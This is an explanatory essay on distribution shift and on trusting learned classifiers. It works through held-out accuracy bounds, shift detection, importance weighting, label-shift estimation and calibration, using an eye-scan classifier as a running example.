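# How confidence estimates and invariance tests support trust in learned predictors under distribution shift

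## What has to be trusted when a predictor meets new data

A learned predictor is a function that a computer fits to examples. Each example pairs an input with its correct label, and training adjusts the function until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The function then maps any new input to a label, a number or a text. Spam filters, translation systems and programs that read medical images are all learned predictors. Nobody writes out the rule that such a function follows, so developers judge it mainly by running it on data with known answers and counting the mistakes. People then use it on other data. Distribution shift is a difference between the test data and the data the predictor is later used on, and it is a common reason why a predictor with excellent test results does badly in practice.

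Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of the retina into "diseased" and "healthy", and labels 90% of clear photographs and 70% of blurred ones correctly. Its developers collected equal numbers of each, so its accuracy on their data is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. That 80% depends on both the classifier and the photographs it was tested on, and most of the trouble with trusting predictors comes from treating such a figure as a property of the classifier alone.

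### Why held-out accuracy counts as evidence

Developers normally set part of their data aside before training and test the predictor only on that part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. If developers tested on the training data instead, a lookup table that stores every training scan next to its diagnosis would score 100%, even though it has no answer for the next patient.

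They also support a quantitative argument. Suppose the developers fix the classifier and then draw $N$ test cases independently from one probability distribution, the training distribution. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the classifier gets case $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Each $X_i$ is then a toss of the same biased coin, whose unknown bias $p$ is the true error rate, and the test error, written $\hat{p}$, is the average of $N$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from $p$. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives for right-or-wrong outcomes, it reads

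$$\Pr(|\hat{p}-p|\ge\epsilon)\le 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2N)}$, which is 0.030 for 2,000 test cases. So if the eye-scan classifier scores 80% on that many held-out scans, the developers can state with 95% confidence that its true accuracy lies between about 77% and 83%. The 95% describes the testing procedure, meaning that if they repeated the test with fresh draws of 2,000 scans, at most one draw in twenty would give a score more than 3 points from the true accuracy.

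The margin shrinks with the square root of $N$, so halving it takes four times as many cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), a paper on the reuse of test sets, calculates that a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence takes 185 cases, while a margin of 1 point at 99% takes 26,492. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat pessimistic because it holds for every error rate and every sample size. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, instead uses the standard deviation of the test error, which is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ cases. For 2,000 cases that is 1.1 points, so two standard deviations give a margin of 2.2 points, where Hoeffding gives 3. The 2.2-point margin relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the test set grows without limit.

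The inequality does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the size of the predictor. Two thousand cases give the same guarantee for a rule with three parameters as for a network with billions, and for images of a thousand pixels as for images of a million. This is possible because the inequality concerns an average, so it gives no assurance about any particular scan. A predictor with 80% accuracy could still fail on every image from one rare type of camera.

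The argument holds only if the predictor does not depend on the test cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis, explicitly fixes one classifier before treating its errors on independent cases as independent. Training data do not meet this condition, because training fits the predictor to them. Test data can also stop meeting it. If developers compare 100 versions chosen in advance, they have to allow for 100 chances of a misleading score, and the margin at 2,000 cases grows from 3.0 to about 4.6 points. If they design each version after seeing how the last one scored, that correction no longer applies.

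The argument also requires the test cases to come from the distribution that people care about. A developer can meet the independence requirement by being careful, but whether this one is met depends on where other people later use the predictor.

### Three ways for the data to change

A clinic with an old camera now adopts the eye-scan classifier. At this clinic, 10% of scans are clear and 90% are blurred, so the accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. The classifier, its success rate on each sort of scan, and the correct label for any given scan are all unchanged. The developers' test was also sound, yet 72% is five points below the bottom of their interval. A larger test set from the original source would have made them more confident in a figure that is wrong for this clinic. With 200,000 scans, they would have reported accuracy close to 80% with a margin of only 0.3 points. If a share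 $c$ of the scans is clear, accuracy is $0.7+0.2c$, which ranges from 70% to 90%.

To say exactly what changed, write $P(x,y)$ for the probability of meeting input $x$ together with correct label $y$. The training distribution is the $P(x,y)$ behind the training data and the ordinary held-out data, and the deployment distribution is the one that the predictor meets in use. Distribution shift is any difference between them. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting $P(x,y)$ into factors,

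$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

and the usual names for kinds of shift, which both the University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes and Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* employ, refer to the factor that moves.

- **Covariate shift**: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. A program that learned to tell cats from dogs on photographs now receives cartoons. The pictures are different, but a cat is still a cat. The clinic's blurred scans are a case of covariate shift.
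- **Label shift**: $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. A program diagnoses flu from symptoms, and winter comes. Flu produces the same fever and cough as before, but many more patients have it.
- **Concept shift**: $P(y\mid x)$ changes. Americans in different regions have different words for the same soft drink, so a translation that is right in one state is odd in another.

These categories are assumptions about what stays fixed, and they can overlap. When flu becomes more common, the probability of flu given a cough also rises, so a label shift usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ as well as $P(y)$. As a rule of thumb, Dive into Deep Learning suggests assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label and label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

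Real failures can be much larger than eight points. The same chapter describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, physical activity, diet and alcohol consumption, none of which had anything to do with the disease. Held-out samples from the same collection would have had the same flaw, so the classifier would have scored almost perfectly on them too. In another case, a company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one texture and the detector had learned that texture.

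Any method that predicts how a classifier will perform on new data without fresh labels must assume something about how the new distribution is related to the old one. The chapter gives an extreme example in which the inputs keep exactly the same distribution but every label flips, so that all cats are now "dogs" and all dogs "cats". A classifier that was right 80% of the time is now right 20% of the time, and no one could discover this by studying the pictures alone. Methods differ in which assumption they need and in how plausible that assumption is in a given clinic.

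### Trust as a contract

The question of whether to trust the eye-scan classifier is incomplete until we specify what the classifier is supposed to do and for whom. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, borrow from sociology the idea that trust always involves a stated or implied contract. On their definition, a person trusts a model with respect to a contract if they believe the model can fulfill it and accept being vulnerable to what the model does. There is therefore no trust where nothing is at stake. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can in fact fulfill that contract, whatever anyone believes.

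*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) formalises the contract as a distribution of data, a set of tasks, and a criterion that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A task is any computable measurement of the predictor's behaviour, so it can concern fairness or running time as well as accuracy. Trustworthiness is then the probability that the predictor meets the criterion, given the evidence so far. Shen acknowledges that this probability is subjective.

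In the eye clinic's contract, the distribution is the clinic's own stream of patients, the task is to label scans correctly, and the criterion might be an accuracy of at least 75%. By the formula above, the classifier meets this criterion wherever at least a quarter of the scans are clear, which is true of the developers' mix but not of the clinic's. People who disagree about whether such a classifier "works" may have different contracts in mind.

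The three parts also show which conclusions a test result supports. In Shen's example, a held-out loss of 1.2 (a loss is a numerical penalty for errors) supports the conclusion that the expected loss is 1.2 on the training distribution, but it does not support conclusions about other distributions. Developers of early deep-learning systems for medicine nevertheless trained and tested on data from hospital A and concluded that the system would do well at hospital B.

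If the clinic has plenty of its own scans with confirmed diagnoses, it faces what Shen calls estimation. It can run the classifier on those scans, count the errors and apply Hoeffding's inequality again, this time to the right distribution. Often the clinic has no confirmed diagnoses, or has to decide before the first patient arrives. It then faces inference, which means reasoning from evidence about other data or other tasks to a contract it cannot check directly.

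People can also trust a model for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose a practical test in which researchers measure how much people trust the model, change its real ability by handicapping it or replacing it with something that always answers correctly, and then measure trust again. If doctors at the clinic rely on the classifier because its screens look polished, their trust will stay the same when its accuracy falls to 50%, which shows that it was unwarranted from the start. A model that people trust for its polished interface may still be good, because a company with money to spend on the interface may also have spent some on the model.

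Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model can be warranted by its reasoning, if a person follows it and finds it sound, or by its behaviour. A patient might similarly trust a doctor after hearing which studies the doctor relies on, or because the doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on behaviour extrinsic, and they equate it with trust in the evaluation. It requires test data that represent future cases, conditions that do not change much in the meantime, and a measure of success that captures what the model is trusted to do. Shen goes further and argues that being able to run a predictor at will is enough to evaluate it, without seeing its internals.

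A contract can be worth having even if it doesn't guarantee high average accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than a coin, but whose errors fall in a recognisable group of cases. Someone who can recognise that group knows when to rely on the model. The eye clinic is a milder example, since a doctor who sees that a scan is blurred can expect 70% accuracy on it rather than 90%.

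Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that vendors of clinical systems make explicit contractual promises of reliable probabilities, consistent performance across the intended patient groups, and safe behaviour when the data shift. Kelly requires a system either to maintain its performance when the data change or to express more uncertainty. Each promise has conditions that count as a breach, such as a statistically significant rise in the mismatch between stated probabilities and outcomes. The paper is a viewpoint article, not a trial, and Kelly concedes that many of the measures have no accepted threshold.

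A clinic that can run the classifier on its own scans, but has no diagnoses to check the answers against, still has three kinds of outside evidence. It can compare its scans with the developers' scans and look for differences. It can use the classifier's confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to each of its answers, provided those probabilities match how often the answers are right. And it can change a scan in ways that should not affect the diagnosis, such as rotating it slightly, and see whether the answer stays the same.

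## Comparing the training data with the data met in use

The clinic with the old camera has a folder of its own scans without diagnoses, and the developers can lend it a folder of theirs. By comparing the two, the clinic can try to find out whether its scans differ overall from the developers', whether that difference lowers the classifier's accuracy, and whether a particular patient's scan is unlike the training data. These are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The folders may differ clearly without any loss of accuracy, and the classifier may misread a scan that looks ordinary.

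### Testing whether two samples differ

Statisticians have established methods for comparing two sets of scans on a single measurement, such as average brightness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of scans in each set that are darker than a given level, and measures the largest difference between the two shares across all levels. But an image has thousands of pixel values, and two sets can have the same distribution of values at every pixel yet differ in which values occur together.

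Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many measurements at once. It starts from a kernel, a function $\kappa(x,x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an experimental comparison of shift-detection methods, use a kernel that equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the images grow further apart. If $p$ is the distribution of the developers' scans and $q$ that of the clinic's, then

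$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim p}[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim q}[\kappa(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\,z\sim q}[\kappa(x,z)].$$

This is the average similarity within the first folder plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If $p$ and $q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

A crude kernel equals 1 when two scans are both clear or both blurred, and 0 otherwise. Two of the developers' scans match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, two of the clinic's match with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and one from each match with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. Finite samples rarely give exactly zero even when the distributions are the same, so the analyst pools all the scans, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how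 often a random split gives a value at least as large as the original. If fewer than 5% do, the analyst concludes that the distributions differ.

The classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell the two sets of data apart. The analyst labels each scan with the folder it came from, trains a new classifier, called a domain classifier, to predict the folder using half of the scans, and uses the other half to test whether its predictions beat chance. In the eye-scan example, the rule "blurred means clinic" is right for 50% of the developers' scans and 90% of the clinic's, or 70% overall when the folders are equally large. The rule would therefore get about 70 of 100 held-out scans right, while coin flips would get 70 or more right less than once in 10,000 tries. The analyst can then look at the scans that the domain classifier assigns to the clinic most confidently, which usually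 shows what kind of difference it has found.

An option that takes less computation is to run the eye-scan classifier itself on both folders and compare its outputs. Rabanser and colleagues took this method, called black-box shift detection, from earlier work on label shift. The classifier reduces each image to a few class probabilities, and the analyst runs one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so each of the $K$ tests has to meet the stricter threshold of $0.05/K$.

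Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They added noise to test images, rotated and moved them, altered them to fool a classifier, or removed images of one class. They varied the strength of most changes, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%), and the number of images available to the test. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

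| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output probabilities, one test per class | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| MMD on the features of an untrained network | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |

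The classifier's own outputs did best overall, even for shifts that were not label shifts, which surprised the researchers. The domain classifier did badly with few images, as expected, since it uses half of them for training. The researchers ran the MMD tests on at most 1,000 images because the computation grows too quickly with sample size.

Sample size also mattered in later experiments, but they did not establish how large a sample is enough. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), a study of aerial-image classifiers, tested two monitoring toolkits on batches of images from a different collection. Larger batches generally raised the detection rate, but the increase varied widely across classifiers and methods, and the same detector could behave differently on another shift.

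### When a test finds nothing

With 10,000 images, even the best method in the table missed about a fifth of the shifts. It detected faint noise in only 10% of attempts at that sample size, so a clinic whose camera adds faint noise would usually find no significant difference. That result therefore means little until we know how large a difference the test could have detected.

More data doesn't always help detect a shift, because many different images can produce the same output. Suppose that half the patients are diseased both at the clinic and in the developers' data, and that the eye-scan classifier errs equally often on diseased and healthy eyes. It then answers "diseased" for half of the clear scans and half of the blurred ones, so its answers have the same frequencies in both sets of scans, although its accuracy is 80% on the developers' data and 72% at the clinic. Comparing answers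 cannot detect this shift even with a million scans, but comparing probabilities might if the classifier is less confident on blurred scans.

A clinic that wants reassurance should ask for a confidence interval instead of a test result. Suppose it inspects 50 scans and finds 25 clear. This matches the developers' mix, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 69% for the true share of clear scans. Since accuracy is $0.7+0.2c$ for a clear share $c$, the corresponding interval for accuracy is about 76% to 84%. The clinic can draw this conclusion only if it knows that nothing except sharpness could have changed.

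### Harmful and harmless shifts

Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the standard MNIST training and test images, although the split is supposed to be random. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. This difference had no noticeable effect on accuracy. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a turntable's rotation and tested it on photographs from the other half. The shift was easy to detect but did not harm the classifier's accuracy.

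*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested an MMD detector on 14 shifts in the data given to two pre-trained networks for tabular data. These networks take a table of labelled rows as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Seven of the shifts were counted as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, and the other seven as harmless. The detector raised the alarm on most batches from all seven harmful shifts, but also on every batch from five of the harmless ones, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it. One of those five was a census dataset on which accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

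No method that uses only inputs can entirely avoid flagging harmless shifts. Let $M$ be the set of inputs that the predictor gets wrong, and suppose the correct label of each input stays fixed. The error rate is then the probability of $M$. A shift changes the error rate only by moving probability into or out of $M$, but an input monitor also reacts to movement elsewhere. If the clinic sends more left eyes than right eyes and the classifier is equally good at both, the monitor should detect a shift even though accuracy should not change. Distinguishing such a shift from a harmful one requires locating $M$, which takes labels. An input monitor can also miss a harmful shift, since a concept shift can ruin accuracy without changing the inputs at all.

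Nguyen and colleagues try to detect harm more directly with a method called CALD. It briefly retrains the network's last layers to stay correct on a small set of old labelled cases while changing the network's original answers on the new batch. These aims conflict less when the new batch is unfamiliar, so the error on the old cases falls further. CALD raises an alarm if this error is unusually low compared with 50 runs on batches of old data. With the better of the two networks for each dataset, it detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. But it almost always gave false alarms on two harmless shifts, and its proof of separation requires shifts more extreme than any of the ten on which the researchers checked the condition. It also needs access to the network's weights. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk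 Decision Systems* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit and similar decisions, describes an alternative by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Its alarms are reliable only if those estimates are accurate on the new data.

If correct labels eventually arrive, the clinic can track the error directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ask whether the error rate in use exceeds the error rate on the original data by more than a tolerance that the user chooses. Their procedure runs as follows:

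- Compute an upper confidence bound on the original error rate from held-out labelled cases.
- As each new label arrives, recompute a lower confidence bound on the error rate in use.
- Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound must remain valid under repeated checking. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at any one moment, so recomputing it every day gives a new chance of a false alarm every day. When Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly applied a standard 90% bound to simulated data whose distribution never changed, the share of runs with a false alarm soon rose above 10%. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however long the monitoring lasts. The probability of ever raising an alarm over a harmless shift then stays below the chosen level. The guarantee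 covers any kind of shift, including gradual drift, but the monitored loss must have a fixed maximum.

In one experiment, a network trained on clean MNIST digits was given distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points of error. Of the distortions reported, only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful. A human reader would probably find this the mildest distortion, so how bad a shift looks is a poor guide to its effect on a network.

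Limiting false alarms makes detection slower. Suppose the developers measured a 20% error rate with a margin of 2.5 points, and the clinic tolerates an increase of 5. An alarm requires confidence that the clinic's error rate exceeds 27.5%. If the true rate were 28%, only half a point higher, a single check would need about 74,000 diagnosed scans by Hoeffding's inequality. If it were 40%, about 120 would be enough. Sharper bounds lower these numbers and continuous monitoring raises them, but small increases still take far more scans to detect than large ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), a paper on statistical monitoring, likewise finds that the expected delay of its own detection scheme depends inversely on the increase in error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a successor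 to Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, aims to shorten the delay while keeping the limit on false alarms.

A clinic with time to diagnose only a few scans can choose them with the domain classifier. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that the classifier assigns most confidently to the new data and checking the predictor on those. They found that this required labels for only a hundredth or a thousandth of the cases. In the eye-scan example, the method picks blurred scans and gives an accuracy of 70%, close to the clinic's 72%. At a clinic where 60% of the scans are blurred, it would still give 70%, although the true figure is 78%. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a problem than to measuring its size.

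### Whether one input is unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection assigns each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. It can therefore check a single medical scan, which is too little data for a two-sample test. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability, and developers treat a low value as a sign of unfamiliar data. Other scores measure how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Developers usually set the threshold to flag a chosen share, such as 5%, of inputs that resemble the training data.

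How well this works depends on how much the two distributions overlap. If no input is more than $r$ times as likely in deployment as in training, then by elementary probability any rule that flags a share $a$ of training inputs can flag at most a share $ra$ of deployment inputs. At the eye clinic the largest ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so a detector that flags 5% of the developers' scans can flag at most 9% of the clinic's. Yet a sample of 100 scans is enough to show that the folders differ, even though hardly any of the clinic's scans is unusual by itself.

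No single detector can catch every possible shift. A usable detector must accept most training inputs. If a new source produces only inputs from a small part of the accepted set, such as scans from a rare camera that supplied 1% of the training data, the detector passes all of them, however badly the classifier does on that camera. Detectors therefore rely on assumptions about how new data will differ from the training data, and a score that detects one kind of shift can miss another. When Nguyen and colleagues applied such scores to batches of data, a nearest-neighbour distance score detected a change of artistic style every time. On a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, it detected the shift in only 10% of cases, although accuracy had dropped by 12.4 points.

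Even a good detector produces many false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of scans come from an unfamiliar source, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of the flagged scans come from that source. A classifier can also be right on a flagged scan and wrong on an unflagged one. The eye-scan classifier is right on about 70% of blurred scans and wrong on about 10% of clear ones.

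### A bound on the error in deployment

Comparing inputs can put a limit on deployment error if we add one assumption about labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the best-known result of this kind. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of two-way classifiers, such as all networks of one design. Write $\epsilon_S(h)$ for the error rate of a classifier $h$ on the training distribution and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for its error rate in deployment. Then for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

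$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(D_S,D_T)+\lambda.$$

The divergence $d$ measures how much the input distributions $D_S$ and $D_T$ differ. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees in training and how often it disagrees in deployment. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest $\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T$ that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

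The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$.

1. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. So $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
2. By the definition of $d$, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in training plus $\tfrac12 d$.
3. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most $\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$.

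Adding these up gives the bound, because $\epsilon_S(h^*)+\epsilon_T(h^*)=\lambda$.

Disagreement between two classifiers doesn't depend on the correct labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate $d$. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a domain classifier to tell the two samples apart. The better the best such classifier separates them, the larger the divergence. In the eye-scan example, if two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can disagree on exactly the blurred scans, then $\tfrac12 d$ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The bound is then 0.2 + 0.4 + $\lambda$, which is at least 60%, while the true error rate is 28%. The bound is this high because it has to cover the worst case, in which the classifier gets all the extra blurred scans wrong. The version for finite samples has a further term that depends on the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$. If the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a standard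 measure of how many patterns a class can fit, is 1,000, that term falls below 1 only with more than 400,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

The clinic cannot calculate $\lambda$ from unlabelled scans, since $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ is an error rate in deployment. Suppose a clinic received exactly the developers' mix of scans but every diagnosis were reversed, like the flipped cats and dogs earlier. Then $d$ is zero, as if nothing had changed, but a classifier with error rate $e$ on the developers' data has error rate $1-e$ at the clinic. The two error rates sum to 1 for every classifier, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound is useless. Only knowledge about how the diagnoses are made can rule this out. If eye doctors use the same signs to diagnose both sorts of scan, there is some reason to expect a small $\lambda$, though the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ may be unable to detect those signs.

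*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that an algorithm learning from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data cannot be sure of success unless the two input distributions are similar and some classifier does well on both. Assuming covariate shift does not make up for the lack of either condition. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) proves that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the input space grows.

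### Reweighting labelled data

With the covariate-shift assumption and enough overlap, the clinic can do much better than a worst-case bound. The deployment error is an average over $P_T(x,y)$, and multiplying and dividing by the training probability turns it into an average over training data:

$$\sum_{x,y}P_T(x,y)\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_{x,y}P_S(x,y)\,\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The ratio is the importance weight. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both distributions it cancels, and the weight becomes $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, which involves no labels.

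A clear scan has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 at the clinic and a blurred one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted accuracy on the developers' labelled data is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.7 = 0.72, which equals the accuracy at the clinic. This calculation needs no diagnoses from the clinic. In practice the weights have to be estimated, and a domain classifier can do this. If it is trained on equal numbers of scans from the developers and the clinic, and gives the correct probability $g$ that a scan came from the clinic, then $w=g/(1-g)$. For a blurred scan, $g$ is 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, which again gives a weight of 1.8.

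Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few cases now count for more. If each outcome has variance $s^2$, a plain average of $n$ outcomes has variance $s^2/n$, and a weighted average has variance $s^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. The weighted sample is therefore worth as much as an unweighted one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

With 500 clear and 500 blurred scans, the weights sum to 100 + 900 = 1,000 and their squares to 20 + 1,620 = 1,640. The effective sample is therefore 1,000,000/1,640, or about 610 scans, and Hoeffding's margin widens only modestly, from 4.3 points to 5.5. If only 10 of the developers' 1,000 scans had been blurred, each of those would have a weight of 90 and the effective sample would be about 12. If none had been blurred, the weight for blurred scans would be undefined, and the developers could not learn from clear scans, however many,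 how well the classifier does on blurred ones. Such gaps in overlap are hard to avoid with images and text.

The clinic also has to be right in assuming covariate shift, but Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, note that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Their own method doesn't assume a type, but it needs two small groups of cases from the deployment distribution with known and different shares of positives. Reweighting can also make a predictor worse when developers use it in training. Ben David and colleagues describe pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

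### Estimating label shift from a confusion matrix

Now take a screening clinic with a good mix of clear and blurred scans but far fewer diseased patients. This is label shift, so the classifier should flag the same proportion of diseased eyes as before, and the same proportion of healthy ones. A confusion matrix records those proportions. Suppose that in the developers' data the classifier answered "diseased" for 80% of diseased eyes and 20% of healthy ones. If a share $q$ of the new patients is diseased, the share of scans it flags is

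$$0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q.$$

If the classifier flags 26% of the scans at the screening clinic, then the disease's frequency there, $q$, is 0.06/0.6, or 10%. Using the share of flagged scans as the estimate would have overstated this frequency by a factor of more than two. With more classes, the analyst writes one such equation per class and solves them together by inverting the matrix of coefficients. Each label's importance weight is then its new frequency divided by its frequency in the training data.

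The classifier is still 80% accurate at the screening clinic because it errs at the same rate on both classes. But only 31% of the patients it flags have the disease, compared with 80% in the developers' balanced data. Whether this shift is harmful depends on what the clinic relies on the classifier to do, and it would be disastrous if the clinic sent every flagged patient to surgery.

The equations have a unique solution only if the matrix is invertible. A classifier that flags half of the diseased eyes and half of the healthy ones produces the same share of flags whatever the prevalence, so the prevalence can't be recovered from that share. When the two rates are close but not equal, small errors in the share of flags become large errors in the estimate, because the calculation divides by the difference between the rates. Here the difference is 0.6, so the 4.3-point margin of error in the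 share of flags from 1,000 scans becomes about 7 points in the estimate of $q$.

The method also gives a wrong estimate without warning if more than the prevalence has changed. Suppose the screening clinic had the old camera too, so that the classifier flags 72% of diseased eyes and 28% of healthy ones. It would then flag 32.4% of the scans, and the equation would give a prevalence of 21% instead of 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider such combined changes normal in medicine, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms.

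### Faulty data and unknown training data

In the examples so far, the patients or the camera changed, and the clinic recorded its data accurately. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the software which prepares the data can also change. Their main example is a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. When people listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if a database fault fills in zeros for active listeners, but those listeners are no more likely to leave than before.

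The researchers simulated each case and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. When behaviour changed, the importance-weighted estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change in the score. Under the database fault, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. The weighting treated active listeners with false zeros as if they were truly inactive, which broke the covariate-shift assumption. When both changes happened together, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.06 for assuming no change.

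Leest and colleagues propose a remedy that uses records from the data pipeline, such as whether a lookup failed for a given row. They reproduce the known faults in old labelled data, then reweight it using only the columns the faults did not affect. For churn data with missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was about 3 points, compared with 5 for importance weighting and 13 for assuming no change. But the researchers injected the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had identified all of them. In a twelve-week illustration, the method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8 that was unrelated to the injected faults.

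A more basic problem is that developers of models trained on material from across the web often cannot say what the training distribution was, because the collection mixes many sources in unrecorded proportions. The clinic's comparison would then lack its folder of training data. Much of the mathematics still holds if we substitute another distribution. Neither the bound nor the importance-weighting identity depends on how the predictor was trained, so $D_S$ can be any distribution from which someone has labelled cases. Leest and colleagues do this with a reference batch, which can be test data or data from an earlier period when the model performed well.

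The substitute cannot show whether an input resembles the training data. It also has to consist of cases that the predictor was not trained on, and developers who don't know what was in the training data may be unable to guarantee that. A classifier that had memorised the reference scans would score 100% on both the clear and the blurred ones, and the weights of 0.2 and 1.8 would then give an estimate of 100% accuracy at the clinic.

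## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

The clinic wants the classifier's confidence to match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of its answers with confidence 0.9 are correct, and similarly at other confidence levels. This property is called calibration. The classifier's design doesn't guarantee it, so developers have to check it on labelled data. The term also covers several conditions, and a classifier can meet the weakest of them without helping the clinic decide which answers to doubt.

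### Calibration of the top answer

The most common definition concerns only the class with the highest probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write $\hat Y$ for that class and $\hat P$ for its probability, and call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p.$$

If a classifier's confidence is calibrated, about 80 out of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of cases, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of ten cases that all have confidence 0.7. If seven of the ten answers are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on that dataset.

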